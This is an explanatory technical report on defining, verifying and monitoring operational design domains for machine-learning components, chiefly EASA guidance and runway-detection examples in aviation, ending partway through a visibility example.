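# Verifying an AI system's operational design domain at design time and monitoring it during operation

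## What an operational design domain is, and why it is checked before and during use

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which an AI component's designers intend it to work, such as weather, time of day, position, lighting and sensor signal quality. The term comes from automated driving. Aviation has since adopted it, and other industries, including rail and manufacturing, are following. An ODD matters most for an ML component, which is a part of a system that contains a trained machine-learning model. Such a model learns its behaviour from example data, so engineers cannot read its limits from a written specification and have to set them themselves. Before release, they check the ODD against the needs of the whole system and gather data and test results from across the ODD. During operation, monitors compare the actual conditions and the component's behaviour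 with what the engineers assumed, and a departure triggers a fallback, which is a switch to safer behaviour.

A simple example is a landing system in which a neural network draws a box around the runway in each camera image, and other software calculates the aircraft's position from the box's location. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) restricts the ODD for the box-drawing task to a single, wholly visible runway with distinctive markings, seen in clear daylight without fog or rain from an aircraft within set limits of position and attitude around the normal approach path. A photograph taken at night or from far off to the side of the approach is outside this ODD. The network may still find the runway in such images, because an ODD covers the conditions in which the designers have undertaken to make a component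 work, not all the conditions in which it happens to work.

### The system's domain and the component's domain

In automated driving, the standard source for the term "operational design domain" (ODD) is J3016, a taxonomy of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International. ACT Research's *What is operational design domain* quotes an older wording, which defines the ODD as the specific conditions for which engineers design a driving automation system or one of its features. The ODD is therefore defined for the driving function as a whole. Road regulators also impose duties that apply when a vehicle leaves its ODD.

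The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the definition in the 2021 edition of J3016 for Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. EASA applies "ODD" to the ML component (the "AI/ML constituent") rather than the complete AI-based system, whose operating conditions it calls the operational domain (OD). Its definition is also more exact, covering the range of each operating parameter, the distribution of values within that range, and any dependencies between parameters, such as a limit on one that varies with the value of another. The distribution matters for machine learning in a way it might not for conventional equipment, since a model trained on a thousand landings at noon and three at sunrise will have learned very little about sunrise landings, even though its training data covers the whole range.

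Aviation engineers already record the conditions in which a product must function, as the certification specification for large aeroplanes requires, but EASA considers this practice too informal for AI-based systems and so uses a formal OD. It refines the OD into an ODD because even a formal OD lacks the detail a developer needs to choose training images. For the runway camera, the OD might cover airports, visibility and phases of flight, while the ODD adds image brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes.

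The OD and ODD ranges need not match. A landing system's OD may include light rain while its camera component's ODD covers only dry weather, so another part of the system must handle the rain. In exceptional cases, EASA also accepts an ODD range wider than the OD's if the additional examples improve the model. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, regard this allocation from system to component as a key challenge because aviation engineers understand it less well than the ordinary refinement of a system into its lower layers.

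Sources often mix the two usages. An "ODD" in an automotive document is usually closer to EASA's OD. Dario and colleagues quote EASA's component-level definition but state their own runway ODD mostly in system variables, such as the aircraft's position and roll angle.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a product or data set meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that those requirements are correct and complete for the intended use. EASA's concept paper has separate objectives for the two. Under one, the applicant validates the component's requirements, and experts in both the system and the component review whether the ODD's parameters, ranges and interdependencies are correct and complete. Under another, the applicant verifies the data against those requirements, including whether the data are complete with respect to the ODD.

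Suppose the ODD for the runway camera allows the aircraft to be up to four degrees to either side of the runway's centreline. Verification would involve counting the images across that range and measuring how well the network performs on them. Validation would involve checking whether pilots actually stay within four degrees, because the limit could be wrong even if the verification was done perfectly.

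A missing parameter is worse than a wrong range, because verification checks against the written ODD and so cannot reveal the omission. For example, on a clear winter day every parameter in the written ODD can be within limits, yet snow on the fields around the airport may make the runway's edges hard to find. EASA uses the word "novelty" for data that fall inside the ODD as written but would have fallen outside it if the designers had included a parameter they overlooked.

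The term "validation data set" also causes confusion. Machine-learning engineers give this name to the data they use to tune a model during training, and EASA keeps it. Good results on this set do not validate the ODD, and they are weak evidence for verification, for which EASA reserves a separate test set.

### Why both stages are necessary

Test results support a claim only about inputs like those in the test. If engineers draw *n* images independently from some distribution *P* of conditions inside the ODD, and the network errs on *k* of them, then *k/n* estimates the probability of an error on the next image from *P*. It provides no statistical evidence about images from a different distribution, such as night approaches, on which the error rate could be anything from zero to one. EASA's definition of generalisation is likewise limited to performance on unseen data from the same distribution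 as the training data. Designers can therefore promise nominal behaviour, i.e. behaviour within the specified performance limits, only inside the ODD.

A model does not reliably signal that conditions have changed. A runway detector processes any image it receives and attaches a confidence score to each box it draws, but it has no separate output to indicate that the scene is unlike those it was built for. Dario and colleagues point out that neural networks are often highly confident when they are wrong. In their tests on corrupted images, a monitor that read the network's internal signals missed roughly two thirds or more of the errors under every type of corruption. Some of the evidence that the component has left its ODD must therefore come from outside the model, during the flight.

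Monitoring cannot replace the checks made before use either. A monitor of operating conditions compares measurements with limits that somebody chose, and an absence of alarms is reassuring only if tests have shown that the component performs well within those limits.

A more basic objection to defining and checking an ODD is that developers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task's inputs. If they could describe everything a runway can look like, they might not need a neural network. Dario and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but answer that conditions such as position, speed and weather can still be specified at the system level, even where the content of an image cannot. This seems right, but it means that the ODD of a perception component will always be an approximation, and that a check on operating conditions will miss some dangerous inputs.

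### The ODD, the training distribution and the model scope

We can distinguish three regions in the space of possible images. The operational design domain (ODD) corresponds to every image taken under permitted conditions. The training distribution contains the kind of images from which the developers drew the training set. The model scope contains the images on which a particular trained model is correct enough to use. Retraining changes the model scope but not the ODD. Nobody can map the model scope completely, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible image.

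The abbreviations OOD and ODD are easy to confuse. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the training data but may lie well within the ODD. In this report, an out-of-domain input is one that arises under conditions outside the ODD.

In their diagram, Dario and colleagues place the training distribution and the model scope inside the ODD. They describe this as a choice made for clarity. In their view, developers should collect training data to represent the ODD, and images from outside it should not reach the model at all. In practice, a dataset can contain many images from outside the ODD. When they compared LARD, an existing set of 12,212 synthetic training images for runway detection, with the position and attitude limits of their ODD, only 7,868 images (about 64%) lay inside. They removed the rest before training.

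The table gives one invented image for each way the regions can differ. In these examples, developers trained a detector on clear-day images of airports surrounded by grass, some of them taken from aircraft banked more steeply than the ODD permits.

| Runway image | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Model correct? | Monitor that should respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steeply banked aircraft, clear day; runway found | No | Yes | Yes | ODD monitor |
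| Steeply banked aircraft, clear day; box drawn around a taxiway | No | Yes | No | ODD monitor |
| Thin fog; runway found | No | No | Yes | ODD monitor |
| Normal approach, clear day, snow on the fields; runway missed | Yes | No | No | OOD monitor |
| Normal approach, clear day, red desert soil; runway found | Yes | No | Yes | OOD monitor, though the alarm is needless |
| Normal approach, clear day, grass; box drawn around a taxiway | Yes | Yes | No | Out-of-model-scope monitor |

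A night approach on which the detector fails is outside all three regions and is the clearest case for an ODD monitor, which checks measured operating conditions against the written limits. The monitor usually needs other sensors, such as satellite positioning for the aircraft's location and inertial instruments for its attitude, because an image alone may not show either. Most ODD monitors apply explicit rules, which engineers can verify and certify with ordinary methods. These monitors will reject the banked and foggy images that the network got right, and they should, because the designers have no evidence that the network would be right again.

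An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data, for instance by comparing an image's brightness with the usual values in the training set. It doesn't measure how well the model performs, so both the snow and the desert may trigger it.

In the last row of the table, neither the conditions nor the image is unusual, so only an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor, which looks for signs of error in the model's internal signals or outputs, has much chance of catching the mistake. Much of the machine-learning literature also calls these methods "OOD detection". Dario and colleagues reclassify them as OMS monitors because an alarm based on the model's internals could come from a strange input or from a model error on a normal one. It is therefore safer to assess a monitor by the data it reads than by its label.

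The three monitors detect different problems. Dario and colleagues blurred and brightened test images and added noise to them, but left the recorded position and attitude unchanged, so their ODD monitor could not detect the corruption. On uncorrupted images, combining all three monitors caught more errors than any one alone, but also raised more false alarms.

### Who asks for this work, and how binding it is

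The most detailed demands come from European aviation, though none appears to have become a final rule as of December 2026. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). EASA expects applicants to define the ODD's parameters and trace them to the OD. It also expects them to include ODD monitoring and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs in the component's requirements, so the paper covers both design and operation. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and offers it to help applicants prepare for approval until rules exist. However, EASA can bring the material into an individual project, for example through a Certification Review Item, which records how a novel design is to show compliance, and the applicant may then see it as more than advice.

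EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (Level 3), in which the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* offers only the proposed version, so Issue 02 remains the latest final version.

The binding rules are to come from a separate process. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA presents the notice as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the general framework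 in the regulations for particular aviation domains. Comments on the first notice closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published the second notice.

Industry is writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, through a joint committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to models that learn from labelled data before release and do not change in service. It also excludes functions that require the two most demanding of aviation's development assurance levels. An earlier EUROCAE page gave a publication target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025, the target had moved to June 2026, with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot under review.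 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

The delay matters in practice because EASA's concept paper leaves the definition of ODD parameters to industry standards. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, argues that developers have no further guidance on how to define an OD or ODD, and proposes a tabular language for doing so. Assessors can already ask whether an ODD exists, whether it traces to the OD and whether monitors check its limits, but they have no agreed method for judging the answers. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA suggests asking applicants in early discussions where the boundaries of the intended domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and how anyone would detect drift or declining performance after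 deployment.

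## Writing an ODD that can be tested

An ODD is testable if an engineer can take any image or recording and decide from measurements whether it lies inside the ODD. Such an ODD would specify "visibility of at least 5 km along the runway" rather than "good visibility". EASA expects applicants to define the ODD's parameters and trace them to the OD, under Objective DA-03 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. EASA's notes on the objective and the few papers that have tried to apply it suggest a workable procedure.

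### From the operational domain to a list of limits

Engineers begin by listing parameters, which Kaakai and colleagues sort into three groups in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. Environmental parameters describe the world outside the aircraft, such as temperature, rain and dust, and include brightness, contrast and blur if the component relies on a camera. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's own state, such as altitude, speed and pitch. System-health parameters describe which failures and how much wear the component has to tolerate, and are easy to forget because training images don't indicate them.

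Each parameter then needs a type and a range. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works through the process for a runway detector. It requires every parameter to make sense to a human and to be either a continuous quantity or a fixed set of named values. Where relevant, it also specifies a distribution, which may vary by location, as the weather does between Toulouse and Montreal.

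An ODD that gives a separate range for each parameter allows every combination of values within those ranges. Real operating conditions seldom include every combination, which is why EASA's definition of an ODD includes dependencies between parameters. For example, a landing system might accept a crosswind of 20 knots on a dry runway but only 10 knots on a wet one. An ODD that listed only "up to 20 knots" and "dry or wet" would wrongly allow a 20-knot crosswind on a wet runway.

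Tracing matters most where the system and the component are described with different parameters. Suppose the landing system has to work between −5°C and 40°C, in mist or bright sun. A network that receives only pixels cannot use a temperature, so Cappi and colleagues translate the weather into ranges of image contrast and brightness, and ask for a written rationale for the translation. Other sensor-level parameters, such as the blur from a vibrating camera, may not trace to anything in the OD. EASA calls requirements on such parameters "derived" and expects the applicant to report them to the engineers responsible for the whole system and its safety assessment. A limit on blur, for example, might rule out landings in turbulence.

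A component's range may be narrower than the system's when the model cannot meet its requirements everywhere, or when data are missing. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off component that must work from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the model's ODD starts at zero feet. The rest of the component must then recognise a take-off from an airport below sea level and handle it without the model. EASA exceptionally accepts a range wider than the system's for one or a few parameters. This can make a model more robust near the limit, but the OD still determines where the aircraft may fly.

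The process is iterative, and EASA suggests that developers could stop once the model or component meets certain performance requirements. This is sensible, but a developer could abuse it by removing difficult conditions from the ODD to improve the model's results. An assessor should therefore ask for earlier versions of the ODD and find out which part of the system now handles each removed condition.

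### A small example: weld inspection

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, describes a much simpler ODD from the French research programme Confiance.AI. The ODD is for a model that checks photographs of welds for defects. Experts in the field set the acceptable conditions for the brightness of the image, the rotation of the part and its displacement within the image. Even with only these three parameters, a tester would need more information than the short description gives.

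| Parameter | Limit as described | What a tester would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Named, without figures | A measure, such as the mean pixel value, with a minimum and a maximum |
| Rotation | −30° to +30° | The orientation that counts as zero, and the axis of rotation |
| Displacement | Up to 5 mm | The reference position, the direction, and a conversion from pixels to millimetres |

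The displacement limit is ambiguous, so two engineers could count different images as valid. A part about 7.1 mm from its reference position can be inside the ODD if the limit applies separately to the horizontal and vertical directions, but is outside if it applies to the total distance. The three limits also omit the type of metal, the shape of the joint and the focus of the camera. If the factory holds these constant, the ODD should include them, because a new camera or product line would otherwise change the conditions without breaking any written limit.

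### Taxonomies and file formats

In automated driving, engineers can start from a published list of parameters. The British specification BSI PAS 1883 (2020) provides a taxonomy (an ordered list of attributes), and ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually known as ISO 34503, standardises a taxonomy and a format for using it to define an ODD. The main branches are scenery (such as road types and junctions), environment (such as weather and lighting) and dynamic elements (such as other vehicles and pedestrians). Rail has had an ODD specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, since May 2025. Farm machinery has no settled equivalent, though *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) proposes a framework.

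A taxonomy helps people remember parameters, but software cannot check a recording against an ODD written in English prose. ASAM's *OpenODD*, a standard from an association of carmakers and their suppliers, therefore defines a data model for ODDs and machine-readable formats for writing them, including spreadsheets and YAML (a plain-text format for structured data). With an ODD in one of these formats, an engineer can automatically check whether a test lies inside it, or list the tests that a change of limits would add or remove. ASAM scheduled the first release for April 2025. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that Volkswagen's affiliate MOIA America is among the companies using the standard.

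ASAM's earlier concept paper for the standard says that no taxonomy can list everything on a road, so an ODD can be complete only relative to a chosen taxonomy, by placing every attribute in it either inside or outside. Two conventions make this practical. Under a restrictive definition, anything the ODD's author does not mention, such as snow, is outside the ODD, and under a permissive one it is inside. The restrictive convention is safer, but neither helps with an attribute that is missing from the taxonomy.

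ASAM also uses "operational domain" to mean the world as it actually is. EASA uses the term differently, so anyone who combines automotive and aviation documents has to check which meaning applies.

A deeper limitation is that taxonomies are trees, which don't capture the relations between things that make many conditions dangerous. For example, neither a "pedestrian" nor a "vehicle" category records that a child is hidden behind a parked van. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that complex ODDs call for more general models that record entities, their properties and the logical relations between them. Such models can express more conditions, but they take more work to review.

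### Categories of data around the boundary

Unlike the road standards, Kaakai and colleagues classify the data that a component can encounter by where it lies relative to the ODD. EASA asks applicants to pay attention to the same categories. The examples below come from Kaakai and colleagues' take-off model, whose ODD covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 0 to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
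|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that should not occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
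| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | The same outlier, recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because a parameter is missing | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in warmer air than the ODD's authors assumed |

Formally, a corner case has "at least one" parameter at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case too. The table instead uses two or more, as in the examples given with the definition.

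The categories are useful because testers and developers need to handle them differently. The model must behave correctly on edge cases and feasible corner cases, so testers look for them deliberately. Developers should keep outliers, inliers and novelties out of the training data. A range check will catch an outlier but not an inlier. To catch inliers, Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing the value with an independent source. Novelties are the hardest to handle, because any feature that would reveal them during operation would already be a parameter.

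A point's category also depends on which ODD applies. A take-off at Mach 0.4 from 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component that contains the model. Sometimes outliers show that the ODD is wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the designers meant to exclude them or the upper limit should have been higher, perhaps Mach 0.5.

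### Boundaries learned from data

Experts can often name the parameters and their outer limits but struggle with the dependencies, especially those that arise from something as complex as weather. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a way to infer the boundary from recorded operation. They treat each record from inside the ODD as an anchor point in a space with one axis per parameter. The affinity of a new condition *x* to anchor *i* is

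α*ᵢ*(*x*) = exp(−*d*²/2),

where *d* is the distance between them, measured in units of a width that the method sets for that anchor and parameter. The affinities to all *N* anchors then combine into a single score:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α*ₙ*(*x*)), where *n* = *N*.

The condition counts as inside the ODD if the score reaches a threshold. Two anchors with affinities of 0.6 give a score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition with many recorded neighbours therefore scores close to one, and a remote condition scores close to zero. The typical gap between neighbouring anchors determines the widths, and isolated anchors get narrower ones. If the developer also has records from outside the ODD, the algorithm repeatedly shrinks the most influential anchor's width until every such record scores below a chosen cap. The threshold is set using records from inside the ODD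 that the developer held back, so that future records from the same source have at most a chosen probability of falling below it.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two experimental collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, one for vertical manoeuvres (622,110 anchors) and one for horizontal manoeuvres (385,925 anchors). They already knew both ODDs, so they could score the learned boundaries on a million points for each system. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the ODD, compared with 79% of all test points for the vertical system and 74% for the horizontal one. However, with the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of valid records, the method accepted only 59% of the valid points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. The 10% limit holds when conditions occur as often as they did in the records, but half of the test points were spread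 evenly over a slightly enlarged version of the permitted ranges, including regions with no records.

The obvious alternative is a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses the data. When the researchers cut a region out of the vertical system's data, the hull still accepted 54.7% of held-out points from that region. Their method accepted 4.2% of those points, and 0.55% once it had examples from the region marked as outside. Sparse data in several dimensions remain a problem. In a five-dimensional test with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and the default rule for widths, the learned and true regions overlapped in at most 2.9% of their combined volume.

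The main objection, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that such a boundary shows where operational data are dense, not where operation is safe. The method can also become circular. If developers learn the ODD from the model's training data, a later check that those data cover the ODD is almost certain to pass. The method looks more useful for suggesting dependencies to experts, or for comparing a handwritten ODD with what happens in service, than for replacing the handwritten ODD.

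### The landing cone

The runway detector shows how an ODD develops for a component more complicated than a weld inspector. The core of its ODD is the "generic landing approach cone", which limits six parameters. *LARD* (2023), the paper that introduced the runway dataset, derived the cone from aeronautical standards.

| Parameter | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Distance along the centreline to the aiming point, 300 m past the start of the runway |
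| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° | Slope of the line from the aircraft to the aiming point |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | Sideways angle from the centreline, seen from the aiming point |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | Heading relative to the runway |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | Nose-down angle |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | Bank angle |

The two path angles build in a dependency on distance. Four degrees to one side is about 390 m at three nautical miles from the aiming point but only about 10 m at 0.08 nautical miles, so the aircraft has to be closer to the centreline as it descends.

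Cappi and colleagues then added the restrictions on runways and daylight that Dario and colleagues later adopted. They first restricted the ODD to positions within the approach cone of only one runway, because an object detector cannot tell which of two parallel runways the pilot intends to use. They then restricted it to clear daylight, because their image source, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. They did not consider this loss critical, and the daylight restriction became unnecessary when they later added Microsoft Flight Simulator as a source. An ODD can therefore reflect the limits of a developer's tools as well as the needs of an operation, and readers cannot tell which restrictions came from which unless the developers record their reasons.

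Dario and colleagues audited the training images against these six position and attitude ranges, as described earlier. They could not check the restriction to clear daylight, because the dataset records no weather or lighting conditions. The 4,344 rejected images each broke at least one limit of the cone, even though the dataset's creators had designed it around that cone. Cappi and colleagues had plotted the aircraft positions and found that they spanned the whole cone, but a plot that shows the data reach every part of the ODD does not show that they all stay inside it. Dataset creators should store a value for every ODD parameter with every image so that each limit can be audited.

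*LARD 2.0* (2026) tightens the cone, divides it into segments and extends the ODD to airports with several runways. It also labels each runway in an image as "In ODD" or "Extended ODD", so a benchmark can take account of both groups.

### What resists parameters

None of the six ranges describes what surrounds the runway. After the audit, Dario and colleagues had images of only 27 runways for training and tuning, and checking them against the ODD would not show whether any were near a desert, a harbour or a city. EASA notes that some parameters, especially in computer vision, need a "semantic" definition, in terms of what the image contains. Such definitions are hard to write. "Snow on the ground" could mean a light dusting or a white field with no visible runway edge, and Cappi and colleagues point out that a list of relevant conditions could be endless.

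They respond by sorting the contents of an image according to how a person would use them. Primary concepts are essential to recognising a runway, such as its four-sided shape and its main markings. Secondary concepts, such as a control tower or tyre marks, can support a decision, but the detector must work without them. Tertiary concepts, such as vegetation, buildings, mountains and water, should make no difference. Features in a fourth group, such as the cars and central divider of a motorway, count against a detection.

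This scheme requires the model to ignore the background instead of limiting the backgrounds in which it can be used. The ODD does not have to list every permitted landscape if engineers can show that the landscape does not affect the result. They can test this by varying the background, or by using explainability methods that estimate which parts of an image affected a detection. If a detector relied on the trees beside a runway, Cappi and colleagues would treat this as a bias and change the training data or retrain the model.

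This seems the best available answer, but it has two weaknesses. The lists describe how people recognise runways, and a network may rely on textures that no expert would think to name. Which concepts belong in each group also depends on distance. From several kilometres away the markings are invisible, so a runway and a straight stretch of motorway can share every primary concept that the camera can still resolve. Engineers may therefore need different lists for different segments of the approach.

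### General-purpose models

A language model that answers questions on any subject has no clear operating boundary, such as an approach cone. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), published by the security company Trail of Bits, argues that assessing the safety of such a model as a whole is therefore intractable, because it has too many applications, each with its own risks. The paper draws a comparison with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. It proposes defining an ODD for each intended use and assessing the risks of each use separately.

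Khlaaf's taxonomy has five categories:

- the application or domain, such as health or finance
- the users and other people involved, including those who label data and those whom the data describe
- the "vector", i.e. the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or an interface
- protected characteristics, such as race and disability
- the assets at stake, such as data, money and computing resources

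Assessors choose an application and work through combinations of the other categories, looking for hazards. One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data under-represent darker skin. She records this hazard under health, end user, training data, race and data, and the harm is a missed cancer. Assessors then rate each hazard by severity and probability, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment until no unacceptable risk remains. She leaves estimating those probabilities to future work.

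The insistence on a named use is persuasive, because without one nobody can say what counts as a failure. The categories in Khlaaf's ODD help assessors find hazards but, unlike the landing cone, they don't set measurable limits on operation. "Health" has no range, and race is a dimension for comparing performance, not a reason to switch the system off. A developer would still have to write measurable limits, such as the languages, document types or medical questions that a particular product accepts.

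More recent proposals focus on agents, AI systems that take actions as well as produce text and whose surroundings are easier to describe. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built from language models, defines the ODD as a certified set of states of the world. The set reflects permission as well as ability. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy may forbid it at certain hours. A fixed rule checks whether the estimated state lies in the set, and all later safety guarantees lapse if the agent leaves it. The rule is easy to audit because the same estimate always produces the same verdict, but the estimate may be wrong, so an agent could pass the check while outside its ODD.

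*SecODD* (2026), which covers agents that defend computer networks, defines the ODD more concretely as a set of permitted combinations of asset type, time window, data sensitivity and defensive response. An agent might be allowed to isolate an office laptop at any hour but only to raise an alert about a production server. An additional rule can extend these permissions in defined circumstances. For example, strong signs of ransomware, together with a recent check of the system's integrity, may temporarily allow the agent to isolate a production machine.

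Every element comes from a finite list, so software can check each proposed action before the agent carries it out. This makes this ODD as testable as the landing cone. The ODD limits what the agent may do and when, but its four lists do not describe the log entries and messages the agent uses to make decisions, so an attacker's misleading message could still cause a harmful action that the ODD permits.

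## Checking the ODD against the system's requirements

A precise ODD can still be wrong for the system that relies on it, so engineers compare it with the system requirements allocated to the ML component. They then report back any limits that the component's developers added.

### From the system to the component

Aviation engineers divide a system into progressively smaller functions, assign the smallest to pieces of hardware or software, and divide the requirements in the same way. Suppose a landing system may misjudge the aircraft's sideways angle from the runway's centreline by at most 0.1°. If the camera mounting and the position software can together add 0.04° of error, the runway detector may add at most 0.06°. If each camera pixel covers 0.02°, the edges of the detector's box can be at most three pixels off. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is typical. The three-pixel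 limit means little without the conditions in which it must hold.

In conventional software, engineers can trace requirements down to the source code. SAE International and EUROCAE point out that they can't do this for a trained model, because the low-level design that training produces doesn't trace directly to functional needs. Their draft standard switches from the ordinary system and safety processes to a machine learning process at the ML component. Mistakes at this point are serious, because nobody will find a missing requirement later by reading the model's weights.

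Under Objective DA-02, EASA lists the minimum an applicant should capture for the component. The examples in the table are invented for the runway detector.

| Kind of requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety, including performance, reliability and resilience | Box edges within three pixels on at least 99.9% of images |
| Information security | Refuse to load a model file without the approved digital signature |
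| Functional | Output one box and a confidence score for each image |
| Operational: ODD monitoring | Raise an alarm if the bank angle exceeds 10° |
| Operational: performance monitoring | Compare the calculated position with satellite positioning |
| Operational: OOD detection | Flag images unlike the training data |
| Operational: data recording | Store each image with its time, position, attitude and visibility |
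| Interface | Accept ten images per second in a stated format |
| Other, such as scalability | Support a second camera without a new processor |

The operational requirements need attention early because they affect what the manufacturer installs. If the ODD limits visibility, for example, the system has to measure it, which a camera alone may not be able to do. Recording is easy to neglect, but if the recorder omits visibility or bank angle, investigators may be unable to tell whether the detector missed a runway inside its ODD, which would be a failure of the detector, or outside it, which would suggest a problem with the monitor.

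### Validation, step by step

Under Objective DA-07, the applicant should validate all these requirements, the ODD, the requirements on data and pre-processing, and the component's preliminary architecture. EASA expects established system development methods to be enough. For the ODD, it anticipates an expert review.

The reviewers first look for missing parameters, for example by talking through a complete approach and asking at each stage what could change the camera image. They then check the parameters' ranges against operating records and their dependencies against what is physically possible. Low sun in front of the camera, for instance, requires a particular combination of runway direction, date and time. EASA also wants the review to cover parameters with semantic definitions, such as weather conditions or the period of the year, which two experts may read differently.

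The next check is whether the OD, the ODD and the component's functional requirements are consistent. For example, if the functional requirements call for detection from three nautical miles (about 5.6 km) and the ODD allows visibility as low as 4 km, no camera working in visible light could satisfy both, even though each number looks reasonable alone. EASA expects applicants to maintain this consistency as well as establish it, so they need to check it again whenever any of the three documents changes.

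Development also produces derived requirements, which don't trace to any system-level requirement. For example, a team may discover that it has no usable images taken with the sun less than 10° above the horizon, and restrict the ODD to sun elevations of at least 10°. Objective DA-08 calls for documented evidence that the applicant has passed every derived requirement to the system's engineers and into the safety assessment. Objective DA-09 calls for evidence that the applicant has validated these requirements and determined their effect on the system's requirements and safety.

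According to EASA's notes, reviewers should identify the function that each derived requirement supports so that they can classify failure severity correctly. The model's developers cannot do this alone, as the sun limit shows. If low sun makes the detector report no runway, the crew loses guidance and knows it. If it instead makes the detector draw a box around a sunlit road, the crew receives wrong guidance that looks normal. Judging how serious either failure would be requires knowing what the rest of the system does with the box.

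Kaakai and colleagues wrote in 2023 that aviation standards did not yet contain a rigorous process for developing and validating a component's ODD, and the planned industry standard is still a draft. Much therefore depends on the reviewers' range of experience. Engineers who have tested only in southern Spain could easily overlook snow. An assessor should ask what the review changed, because a review that changed nothing in a complex ODD probably wasn't thorough.

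### Questions for a reviewer

*Does every operating condition of the system fall inside the ODD or have a planned response?* The reviewer can check the OD line by line, including combinations of conditions and equipment failures. Kaakai and colleagues suggest two requirements for conditions that the component must handle but its model cannot. The model shall not receive inputs from those conditions, and the component around it shall receive and process them. If developers write only the first requirement, the aircraft is left without the function in those conditions.

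One check is whether the system can measure each ODD boundary during operation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, by Friedrich Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), has an ODD table with a column for the sensor or other source behind each parameter. If a parameter has no direct sensor, the crew might check the condition before departure (for instance, whether the destination has the right runway markings), or the system might measure a substitute such as image contrast. A limit that can't be checked in any of these ways restricts the test data but has no effect in flight.

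*Does each range trace to a requirement?* Every relevant OD parameter should have an entry in the ODD or a reason for leaving it out, and every ODD range should trace back to a system requirement or be labelled "derived". Ranges that exactly match the available data are suspect, as the runway detector's daylight restriction showed.

EASA's September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities adds the questions of whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions and how it links to the safety assessment.

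### A mismatch over visibility

Suppose a landing system's OD permits approaches in visibility down to 2 km. The runway detector has to work over the last 1.5 km before the runway and may miss it in at most 0.10% of images. Tests give these invented results:

| Visibility | Share of approaches | Images with a missed runway | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km or more | 90% | 0.04% | Yes |
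| 3.5 to 5 km | 6% | 0.08% | Yes |
| 2 to 3.5 km | 4% | 0.90% | No |

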